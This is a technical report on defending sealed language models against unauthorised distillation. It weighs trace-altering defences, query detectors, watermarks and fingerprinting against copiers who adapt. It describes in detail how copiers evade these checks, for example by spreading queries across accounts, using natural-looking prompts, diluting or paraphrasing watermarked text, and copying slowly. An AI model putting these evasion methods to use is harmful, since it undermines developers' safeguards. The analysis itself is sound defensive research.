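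Savani and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-weight teacher and two 3-billion-weight models, a Qwen stand-in and a Llama student. On GSM8K, lowering the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% lowered the student's from 65% to 56%. On MMLU, lowering the teacher's accuracy by four points lowered the student's from 52% to 40%. During training, the student's error fell on its training text but rose on new problems, so it was learning to reproduce the text without learning to solve the problems.

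Stronger settings harm honest users more. Libon and colleagues estimate that the student's accuracy falls by about 40% when the teacher's falls by 20%, in settings that leave the teacher at 70% or better on GSM8K. A model that goes from 90% to 70% gives three times as many wrong answers. With the teacher at 70%, Savani and colleagues could make a student trained directly on the altered answers less accurate than it was before distillation.

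### Other ways to alter a trace

*DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) retrains only the teacher's final layer, which turns its internal numbers into token scores. The training aims to keep the answers right while pushing the teacher's token probabilities away from those of a stand-in student. This push applies only to the reasoning, not to the final answer. Because the change is in the weights, it adds no computation to each answer.

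The defence changed the teacher's scores only slightly, from a gain of 2.1 points to a loss of 2.4 on the tests reported. Students with about a billion weights scored 8 to 39 points lower, but the paper is inconsistent about the baseline. In one place it compares them with the student before any distillation, and in another with a student of the unaltered teacher. The first comparison would mean that copying made the student worse, and the second only that it learned less. There is also little room for error in setting the defence's strength, since at about three times the default both teacher and student fell to near zero.

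**Rewriting the finished trace.** Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, have the teacher write normally and then change the result. In one version, a second model is told to rewrite the trace so that it is less useful for training. In the other, an optimisation procedure searches for the changes that most harm a student. *The Distillation Game* reports from its own test that rewriting can seriously reduce the quality of the traces. Rewriting also takes extra computing, because for a 3,500-token trace another model must write something of similar length.

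*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the traces and tests whether a copier can undo the change by cleaning them before training. Rewriting them with DIPPER, a program that swaps words and reorders sentences, did not restore the student model's performance. But DIPPER is an older tool that makes surface edits, and a copier today could use a much stronger open model.

**Deleting a few key sentences.** These methods can produce visibly garbled text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace from antidistillation sampling that contains "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber" and one from DOGe that contains "savings account vertical straight line". Such text annoys readers and lets a copier see that a defence is running. Savani, who led the work on antidistillation sampling, co-wrote the paper.

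Hartman and colleagues therefore change as little as possible. They prove a limit for the simple case where the developer adds random noise to the scores of $k$ tokens. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected statistical distance between the altered and normal text (the KL divergence) is at most

$$\frac{k\sigma^2}{2}$$

so changing half as many tokens halves the limit. Their practical method, TraceGuard, uses deletion instead. It removes up to 10, 20 or 50 sentences that begin with words such as "Wait" or "Hmm", where a model typically changes its plan or doubts itself. Other research suggests that these sentences strongly affect where the reasoning goes, although they contain little of the solution. The final answer stays the same, so the teacher loses no accuracy.

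With up to 50 deletions per trace, TraceGuard lowered the 3-billion-weight Llama student's score from 20.9% to 15.8% on MATH and from 49.2% to 38.2% on MMLU. Antidistillation sampling brought the same student down to about 16% on MATH, but it also lowered the teacher's own score by seven points. TraceGuard won't protect a model that doesn't use the words it targets. At this setting it also deleted a third of the trace on MATH, which is already a large step toward hiding it.

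**Linking the randomness between accounts.** The "lossless" method of Diao and colleagues, which gives similar questions from different accounts the same random numbers, leaves every single account with normal answers. In their tests it reduced what students learned but did not stop it:

| Student and test | Before distillation | Normal answers | Linked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
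| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The paper's text reports larger reductions on GSM8K than its table does, and does not explain the difference. Even by the table's figures, students lost between 19% and 44% of their gain.

### Independent tests

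Jiang tested nine defences with the same 10,000 prompts and the same student model. The defences were three strengths of paraphrasing, three rates of deliberately wrong answers, two length limits, and removal of the reasoning. This table gives the strongest setting of each type. The chat score is out of ten, and the last column gives the share of its own mathematics score that the teacher lost.

| Defence | Student, maths | Student, programming | Student, chat | Teacher's loss, maths |
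|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | none |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 24% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 84% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that weakened the student much, but it also badly damaged the teacher's performance in mathematics. Paraphrasing left the student slightly better at mathematics and made the teacher worse at programming, because the paraphraser broke some of the code. Giving wrong answers to 30% of prompts harmed honest users far more than the copier.

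The experiment is weak evidence for Jiang's claim that defences of this kind mostly fail. Guha and colleagues' score for the untrained model suggests that even the unaltered answers taught the student no mathematics, in which case there was no learning for a defence to prevent. Jiang also left out antidistillation sampling and used a teacher and student from the same family. Still, the paraphrasing result suggests that rewriting answers doesn't spoil them for training, so a copier who suspects alteration can have an open model rewrite them all and probably lose little.

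Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with the same models, problems and training settings as Savani and colleagues, changing only what the copier was allowed to do. They used five strengths of the defence, each of which kept the teacher scoring 70% or better.

- **Cleaning the text.** Simple processing of the collected answers, with no extra queries, lifted the student above its untrained accuracy at all five strengths. The original tests had assumed that a copier would train on the text exactly as it arrived.
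- **Asking more often.** With twice as many queries for the same prompts, the student almost fully recovered at the three mildest strengths.
- **A small interface change.** Letting the user supply a single token at the start of each answer added about five points, and with larger query budgets the student recovered almost completely at all five strengths.

Preventing users from writing the start of the model's answer does little to stop copying when the answers are unaltered, but a developer who relies on altered answers has a strong reason to do it.

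### A copier who adapts

*The Distillation Game* treats the problem as a contest between teacher and student. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a value $v(x,y)$, which measures how much a student would gain by training on it. The developer wants to release answers of low value without straying far from normal ones. The copier wants to concentrate on the valuable answers among those it has. The best response of each has the same form:

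$$\text{teacher: } p_{\text{released}} \propto p_{\text{normal}}\, e^{-\lambda v} \qquad \text{student: } p_{\text{training}} \propto p_{\text{released}}\, e^{\eta v}$$

The teacher makes an answer of value $v$ to the student rarer by the factor $e^{-\lambda v}$, and the student can undo much of this by giving more weight to the valuable answers that remain. The teacher's parameter $\lambda$ and the student's parameter $\eta$ depend on how far each can depart from its starting point. Antidistillation sampling is approximately the teacher's best response when $v$ is the improvement that one training step on the answer would bring.

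The paper also proposes a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts (PoE), which blends the teacher's probabilities with the stand-in's:

$$p_{\text{released}} \propto p_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\gamma}\; p_{\text{stand-in}}^{\,\gamma}$$

This makes the teacher avoid words to which a weaker model would assign low probability. The table compares a student that trains on every answer equally with one that gives useful answers more weight. Time is relative to the unaltered teacher.

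| Test and defence | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, adaptive | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 |
| GSM8K, PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9 |
| MATH, PoE | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3 |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score on GSM8K by 23 points, but it lowered the adaptive student's by only five, the same drop as the teacher's. The adaptive student involved no extra queries or rewriting, so a copier who put in more effort should do at least as well. An AI judge rated PoE's traces easier to follow, and its ratings agreed fairly well with a person's on a sample of 30.

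All of these students learned by imitation alone. In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that such defences work against some training methods but not others. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning erased most of the benefit of hiding traces. Altering traces may work no better, because here too the student needs only an occasional success for reinforcement learning to build on.

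### If honest users have to ask twice

How many queries should a fair test allow the copier? Libon and colleagues propose what they call the matched-utility budget, the number of queries an honest user would need to get correct answers from the altered model. An altered model makes more mistakes, so an honest user who needs a correct answer has to ask again. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, the user needs $1/p_i$ attempts on average. For $D$ problems, the budget is

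$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

If the defence lowers the model's accuracy to 70%, and every problem has the same 70% chance of being solved, users who repeat a question until they get a correct answer will ask 1.43 times on average. Real problems vary in difficulty. If the model always solves half of them and solves the other half 40% of the time, its accuracy is still 70%, but the average rises to 1.75. If it solves each problem half the time, honest users ask twice on average, so a copier who asks twice behaves no differently from them.

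A stronger defence therefore gives the copier a larger budget. Libon and colleagues found that the matched budget restored almost all of the student's accuracy at the stronger settings, where extra mistakes were most common. They counted only problems that the teacher solved within 16 attempts, so the true budget is somewhat larger.

The argument assumes that users can recognise a wrong answer. A programmer whose tests fail will ask again, but a claims handler who gets a wrong summary of a medical report may simply use it. The copier can't pick out the right answers in that kind of work either, but wrong answers do a student model surprisingly little harm. Guha and colleagues found no significant gain from filtering them out, and Jiang's student model lost about one point in mathematics when 30% of its training answers were deliberately wrong. The mistakes would therefore harm the customer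 more than the copier.

Someone copying a sealed model has far more than the matched budget. The example server can answer 50,000 useful prompts a second time in less than six hours, and in a month of idle nights and weekends it could answer each of them about 90 times.

### Running the defence in the enclave

With the enclave, attestation would stop the customer from switching the defence off, and the stand-in model would stay secret. Savani and colleagues compare their method to a stream cipher, because the change to each token depends on a hidden model and is hard to reverse. But the copiers in the independent tests sampled more, cleaned the text or chose better examples instead of reversing the changes, and the enclave doesn't prevent any of that.

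If antidistillation sampling made the example server 2.9 times slower, as on GSM8K, ten busy hours of staff requests would take 29 hours to answer, and the customer would need three servers to do the work of one. With PoE, the same requests would take 16 hours. The copier would also wait longer for answers, but would still get through 50,000 prompts in less than a day.

These figures come from a teacher only about twice the size of its stand-in. Savani and colleagues note that a much smaller stand-in would reduce the overhead. Running two copies of a 3-billion-weight model beside one with 671 billion might add only a few per cent. It is unclear whether such a small stand-in would protect against a copier who trains a student with hundreds of billions of weights, because the students in these studies have at most 8 billion. DOGe avoids the speed problem, and the developer can update the one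 layer it alters without resending the whole model to the customer.

DOGe, trace rewriting and TraceGuard all alter reasoning traces, and the other methods were tested on traces or worked solutions. If a sealed model keeps its traces in the enclave, the developer can alter only its final answers and tool calls. Altering a tool call is likely to break the customer's software, and copiers of hosted models have mostly wanted records of long tasks that are full of tool calls. Altering final answers makes the product itself worse. Altered traces are therefore best seen as an alternative to hidden ones, for a developer whose customer insists on seeing the model's reasoning. An auditor who needs to check each step would get little from a trace that the developer has made hard to follow, though PoE's traces might be good enough.

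A free user of a hosted chatbot may put up with slightly worse answers, but a bank that has bought a server and a licence will compare the sealed model's accuracy with the hosted version's. On GSM8K, altering the answers enough to lower the adaptive student's accuracy by five points also made the answers themselves five points less accurate, which is a lot for such a customer to lose. An open model that was two or three points behind the unaltered original would now be ahead of the sealed one.

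A customer who runs the model on sealed hardware can test the defence as often as they like without the developer seeing. They can ask questions with known answers, measure how often the model fails, and train trial student models on different selections of its output. The defence stays the same until the next update, so what they learn about it remains useful for months.

Linked randomness has none of these drawbacks, but it does nothing against a single customer. If several customers sold their logs to the same buyer, it could make those logs less useful. Each enclave could derive its random numbers from the same secret key, so the servers wouldn't need to communicate. Analysis by Diao and colleagues suggests the benefit would be small. The method works when the copier's questions fall into far fewer groups of similar questions than there are accounts, as when hundreds of accounts ask about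 one skill. But a dozen insurers' logs would cover thousands of topics.

### Altering answers only for suspects

The US agencies advise altering answers only for suspected copiers, which would spare honest customers if the developer could identify the suspects. Diao and colleagues describe several systems for identifying them on hosted services. One, QUEEN, tracks how sensitive a user's queries are and starts altering the token probabilities it returns once that sensitivity passes a threshold. Copiers get around such systems by using many accounts.

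Every request to the sealed model passes through the enclave, whichever employee or program sent it, which helps in detecting copying. But a program in the enclave has only the prompts and their timing, which is much less information than a hosted service has, since a hosted service can also compare accounts and internet addresses. A customer that runs 10,000 insurance claims through the same template overnight looks much like a copier, and so does one that is testing the model on a large set of problems before relying on it.

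False alarms would be common even with a good detector. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sealed customers are copying, and that the detector catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 5% of honest customers. It would flag 18 copiers and 49 honest customers, so almost three-quarters of the altered servers would belong to honest customers. The operator of a hosted service can have someone read the flagged prompts before acting, but the developer of a sealed model can't. A hospital could receive deliberately worse answers because of a false alarm and have no way of finding out why, and the legal risk alone would put off most developers.

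The customer can also test the detector offline, varying its requests until the answers return to normal. It would be safer for everyone if the enclave responded visibly to suspicious use, such as by slowing down or waiting for a new token allowance. This would also give an honest customer a reason to call the developer. Neither altered answers nor a visible response would affect a customer that trains a student model on its employees' ordinary conversations, because nothing it sends to the original model is suspicious.

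## Detecting copying and proving it afterwards

A developer can look for copying while someone is collecting the model's answers, or test a suspected copy once it exists. Most research on both tasks assumes a hosted service, where the developer reads every prompt and can compare thousands of customers.

### How query detectors work

*PRADA* (2018) describes an early detector for image classifiers. For an ordinary user, the distances from each new picture to the most similar earlier one in the same class roughly follow a bell curve. Copiers at the time made most of their queries by altering earlier ones in fixed steps, so their distances bunched around a few values. Once it has 100 distances, PRADA computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the statistic is below a threshold.

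On a classifier of handwritten digits, the PRADA detector detected two copying methods within 130 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a road-sign classifier, it missed one method until the researchers raised the threshold. The higher threshold also caused many false alarms on pictures like those a car takes as it approaches a sign.

PRADA looks for artificial queries, so a copier can avoid it by sending natural ones. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA barely reacts to real photographs from a different source, even when they make up 30% of the queries. PRADA also does no better than chance on text prompts. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026), the original procedure flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of copiers.

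Their own detector compares batches of prompts. A small language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a formula measures how similar any two prompts are. For a batch $X$ of new prompts and a batch $Y$ of known honest ones, the test computes

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(X,X) + \bar{k}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,Y)$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between pairs of prompts. If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, prompts resemble the other batch as much as their own, and the result is near zero. The developer sets the threshold by comparing many pairs of honest batches, so it needs no examples of copying.

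With 1,500 prompts in a batch, the test flagged 0.3% of honest batches and every batch that came entirely from a copier. It caught 93.7% of batches in which one prompt in ten was the copier's, and 59.0% when it was one in twenty. The test worked much worse on small batches. In a separate run with one copier prompt in twenty, it caught 1.2% of batches of 100 prompts and 74.4% of batches of 1,500.

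Copiers who sent medical questions or filled-in templates were easier to catch. Passages based on encyclopedia text were harder to spot when they made up a small share of a batch, because they resembled the honest prompts. When Liu, Guo and Dong had a copier choose prompts closer to honest traffic, detection fell from 84% to 70% for batches in which one in twenty prompts came from the copier, but the student model's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%.

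### Why natural prompts pass

A detector of this kind can only measure how unusual the prompts are, and honest users can be unusual too. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, proves a limit that follows from this. Suppose that in a share $\pi$ of weeks some honest group sends prompts with the same statistics as the copier's, and that the developer accepts false alarms in a share $\alpha$ of honest weeks. The chance of catching the copier in a given week is then at most

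$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If an honest group looks like the copier in one week out of ten, and the developer accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, no detector can catch the copier in more than 10% of weeks.

Khilar tested detectors on real chat logs with 50 copying accounts hidden among honest ones. Each copying account sent no more prompts than an ordinary user, and detectors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing. Detectors that compared accounts to find groups whose topics shifted together did much better. In 86% to 100% of weeks, they caught a campaign that used a published mathematics dataset, with about 2% false alarms. When half of the copier's prompts came from real users, the best detector still caught it in at least half of the weeks. A campaign that used only real users' prompts, with extra weight on mathematics, was caught in at most 4% of weeks.

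A very small student that lacked the skill gained only 2.2 points on school mathematics from 3,000 of those natural prompts, compared with 10.4 from the dataset prompts. A stronger student, with half a billion weights, learned as much from natural-looking prompts as from the others, and 100 were enough. A copier that starts from a capable open model may therefore lose little by disguising its prompts, at least on easy skills.

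Comparing accounts also produced false alarms. When a group of honest users ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, the main detector flagged the group about 80% of the time, as often as it flagged copying. Copying accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts in the main experiments. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught copiers and kept false alarms low.

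In the October 2026 benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, the detectors also failed on natural prompts, flagging 5% or less of the batches drawn from the benchmark's fixed pool of prompts.

### Signs that only a hosted service has

Hosted providers use much more than prompts to detect copying. Anthropic linked the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The largest campaign it has reported, with over 151 million exchanges in three months, used a single fixed prompt across more than 3,500 accounts, according to Khilar.

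Timing can connect accounts even if nobody reads the prompts. A copier's software has to decide which account sends each request. Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program waits for one answer before asking for the next. There are never more than eight accounts busy, and the total stays unusually steady. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, measures this with a ratio:

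$$R = \frac{\text{variance of the total number of requests in progress}}{\text{sum of the variances for each account}}$$

The ratio is about 1 for independent users and lower for accounts that take turns. When another alarm had already identified a fifth of a group's accounts, timing statistics could usually pick out the rest within 20 minutes. But they also picked out ten accounts that a legitimate company used to spread out its work, because timing can reveal that accounts share software but not what the software is for.

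At a sealed site, every request comes from the same organisation, and most of these signs lose their meaning:

| Sign on a hosted service | The same sign at one lawful sealed customer |
|---|---|
| Many accounts share a payment method | There is one contract and one payer |
| Accounts take turns | Normal for a company program that uses several access tokens |
| Many accounts send the same prompt template | Normal for claims forms and software agents |
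| Internet addresses point to a rival AI company | Requests come from the customer's own network |
| Other AI companies report the same suspects | Other companies never see the traffic |
| Very high volume | The customer bought the server for heavy use |

### Reporting a score instead of the prompts

The developer could recover some of these signs by reading the customer's prompts, but that would defeat the purpose of a sealed model for customers who bought one to keep their data private.

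A possible compromise is to run the detector inside the enclave and release only its result. The test by Liu, Guo and Dong suits this because it produces one yes-or-no flag for each batch. The example customer's 64,800 answers a day make about 43 batches of 1,500, or 302 a week. If the enclave sends out only the weekly number of flagged batches, that number has 303 possible values and carries at most 8.3 bits of information, compared with about 4,000 bits in a single 4,000-token answer at one bit per token. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, an honest customer would have about one flagged batch a week, so the developer should react only to a much higher number.

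Even a short report can reveal something sensitive. The number it contains might jump in the week that a bank's lawyers start work on a secret merger. The developer also writes the detector, and could make it count prompts about a competitor instead of prompts that look like copying. Attestation proves which program is running, but somebody has to read the program to know what it counts. A customer who reads it can also work out how to avoid detection. An independent auditor could inspect the code instead, and would have to do so again after each update. The customer should see every report before it leaves the site.

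The detector needs examples of honest traffic, and a sealed site has no good source of them. A detector set up on public chat logs could constantly flag an insurer, whose prompts look different. If it is set up on the customer's own past traffic instead, copying that began on the first day will be treated as normal. When Liu, Guo and Dong mixed copying prompts into the honest examples at a rate of one in twenty, the test flagged 63% of honest batches and only 0.3% of batches that contained the same proportion of copying.

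Even with clean examples, a customer that copies the model slowly would be very hard to detect. If it spreads 50,000 useful prompts over a year, only about three of the 1,500 prompts in each batch are for copying, far below the one in twenty at which detection starts to fail. The customer could also take prompts from its own logs, which would resemble its ordinary work, or train on answers already in those logs, which would require no new prompts.

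A detector in the enclave is most useful against a careless copier, such as an employee who runs a public dataset through the model overnight. The alarm could go to the customer's own security team, which avoids most of the privacy problem, and an honest customer has good reason to act on it. Alerting the customer does not help if the customer is the copier.

### Marks that pass into a student

The developer can also mark the answers so that a model trained on them picks up the mark. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) uses "radioactivity" for the trace that marked text leaves in a student model.

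A common watermark favours certain words. Before the model picks each token, a secret key and the last few tokens together select a "green" part of the vocabulary, say a quarter of it. The model then adds a small bonus to the scores of green tokens. The October benchmark used a bonus of 2, which makes a green token about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. If every word were equally suitable, 71% of tokens would be green. Real text has a smaller excess of green tokens, because often only one word fits.

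A student trained on this text learns a faint preference for the same tokens. To test a suspect model, the developer asks it to write text and counts the green tokens with the secret key. If $g$ of $n$ tokens are green and the green share of the vocabulary is $\gamma$, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

An innocent model should produce about 2,500 green tokens in 10,000. If the suspect model produces 2,700, $z$ is 4.6. The probability that an innocent model would score at least this high by chance (the p-value) is about two in a million. An excess of two percentage points can therefore be strong evidence when there is enough text.

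*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that its test gave a p-value below 0.00001 when only 5% of the student's fine-tuning text was watermarked. The test can sometimes detect copying at lower shares, but a copier can dilute the watermarked text. Someone with 50,000 watermarked answers could reduce their share to 5% by adding 950,000 unmarked answers of similar length from an open model.

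Other marks use the same idea. GINSEW hides a wave-like pattern in the model's token probabilities. Diao and colleagues describe antidistillation fingerprinting as a penalty the developer applies while the model generates text. The version in the October benchmark depends on a secret key and the two preceding tokens, and is meant to leave a trace strong enough to detect in the student.

In that benchmark, the marks did not reliably survive training on 1,000 answers. The antidistillation fingerprint left no detectable trace in two of three students and almost none in the third. A thousand answers may be too few to teach a student the mark, since the students learned little else from them. A student trained on a million answers from a sealed model might pick up much more of the mark, but the benchmark didn't test that.

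Sealing helps the developer because the customer can't switch off the watermark or read its key. Each customer's server can have its own key, so a mark in a leaked copy would point to a particular server.

### What paraphrasing does to a mark

Which tokens count as green depends on the exact words before them. When another model rewrites the text, it picks words without access to the key, and each edit also changes which of the next few tokens count as green. After a thorough rewrite, the share of green tokens should be close to the 25% expected by chance.

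The October benchmark tested two ways of rewriting answers that carried the radioactive watermark, and trained a new student on each version. One used the paraphraser DIPPER, and the other translated the answers into French and back.

| Student's training text | p-value | Accuracy | Similarity to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked answers | 0.90 | 58.3% | 0.374 |
| Marked answers | 0.31 | 58.1% | 0.377 |
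| Marked, then paraphrased | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.173 |
| Marked, then translated twice | 0.80 | 48.6% | 0.088 |

Paraphrasing the text and translating it twice both moved the result back towards that of the unmarked text. However, a p-value of 0.31 was no evidence of copying to begin with, so the experiment can't show how well a strong mark would survive. Translating twice lowered the student's accuracy by almost ten points, and paraphrasing lowered it by two. Similarity to the teacher fell sharply in both cases, but that matters little to a copier who wants a capable model.

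A copier could also paraphrase the answers with a stronger model than DIPPER. Rewriting 50,000 answers of 4,000 tokens each with a strong open model would cost about $100 at the price SemiAnalysis estimates for Kimi K3. Heavy paraphrasing did not harm Jiang's student model. A watermark is therefore more likely to expose a copier who doesn't suspect it is there.

### Fingerprints without marks

A developer who hasn't marked its model's answers can still compare how the protected model and the suspected copy behave, which is called model fingerprinting. The benchmark tested DuFFin, a method that gives both models the same 508 multiple-choice questions and measures how often their answers match.

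The three copies agreed with their teacher on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions. Four models that hadn't trained on the teacher's answers in the experiment agreed with it on 28%, 36%, 55% and 71%. When each copy was paired with each of these models, the copy had the higher score in only 2 of the 12 pairs, so picking the higher scorer as the copy would have been worse than guessing.

The 71% figure is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller sibling of the teacher from the same company, so some resemblance was expected. But agreement is weak evidence of copying even between unrelated models, because competent models often both choose the correct answer. Shared mistakes would be better evidence, as would unusual behaviour that no other model has, but a student trained on 50,000 answers about insurance may have learned few of its teacher's quirks.

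### False accusations

A p-value is reliable only if the assumptions behind it hold. In the October benchmark, one student trained on unmarked answers scored a p-value of about 2.6 in 100 million on the radioactivity test, almost the same as its counterpart trained on marked answers. Anyone who relied on the p-value alone would have accused the first student's maker with near certainty. The benchmark doesn't explain the score. One possible cause is repeated phrasing, because the formula treats every token as a separate piece of evidence.

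A developer can guard against false positives by running the same test on many innocent models, preferably of the same size and type as the suspect. If some of them also get extreme scores, the suspect's score is weak evidence of copying. The developer should also commit to its key in advance, for example by depositing a copy with a third party. Otherwise it could try many keys after seeing the suspect's text and report the one that gives the best result.

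Giving each customer a separate key creates a similar problem. If a developer with 1,000 customers tests a suspect model against all 1,000 keys, it should expect one p-value below 0.001 by chance. With a threshold of 0.00001, the chance of accusing at least one innocent customer is still about 1%.

A genuine mark can also reach a model innocently. A customer is normally free to publish reports it wrote with the sealed model, and another company might collect them from the web as training data. The mark would then point to the customer's server, although the customer never trained a model. An employee or an intruder may also have taken the answers. The test can show that marked text reached the student's training data, but the developer needs logs, contracts or witnesses to prove who put it there.

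### What a positive finding achieves

To test a copy, the developer has to get text from it. That is easy if the customer publishes the copy or sells access to it. If the copy only runs on the customer's internal network, the developer may never learn that it exists, and air-gapped sites are the hardest to check. A contract can give an independent auditor the right to test the customer's models, but the auditor depends on the customer to disclose all of them.

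A good test result supports a claim for breach of contract if the contract forbids training on the answers. It also gives the developer grounds to refuse a renewal or stop issuing token allowances, and the developer could warn others before they sell to the same customer. Diao and colleagues likewise note that, for hosted services, a watermark allows attribution and legal recourse but doesn't prevent distillation.

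Detecting the copy and proving where it came from does not disable it, because it runs without the developer's key. On the earlier estimates, the customer could collect 50,000 answers and train on them within a day, so the copy could be in use months before anyone tests it. A court could order the customer to delete it, but the developer would have to trust the customer to obey or have someone check.

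The threat of a lawsuit probably deters a bank or hospital, which has assets and a reputation to lose and regulators to answer to. It is much less effective against a customer that has come under sanctions or moved out of reach of the courts, although this is a case where the developer most needs to withdraw the model. Once a customer has published the copy's weights, it can't recall what other people have downloaded, even if it obeys the court.
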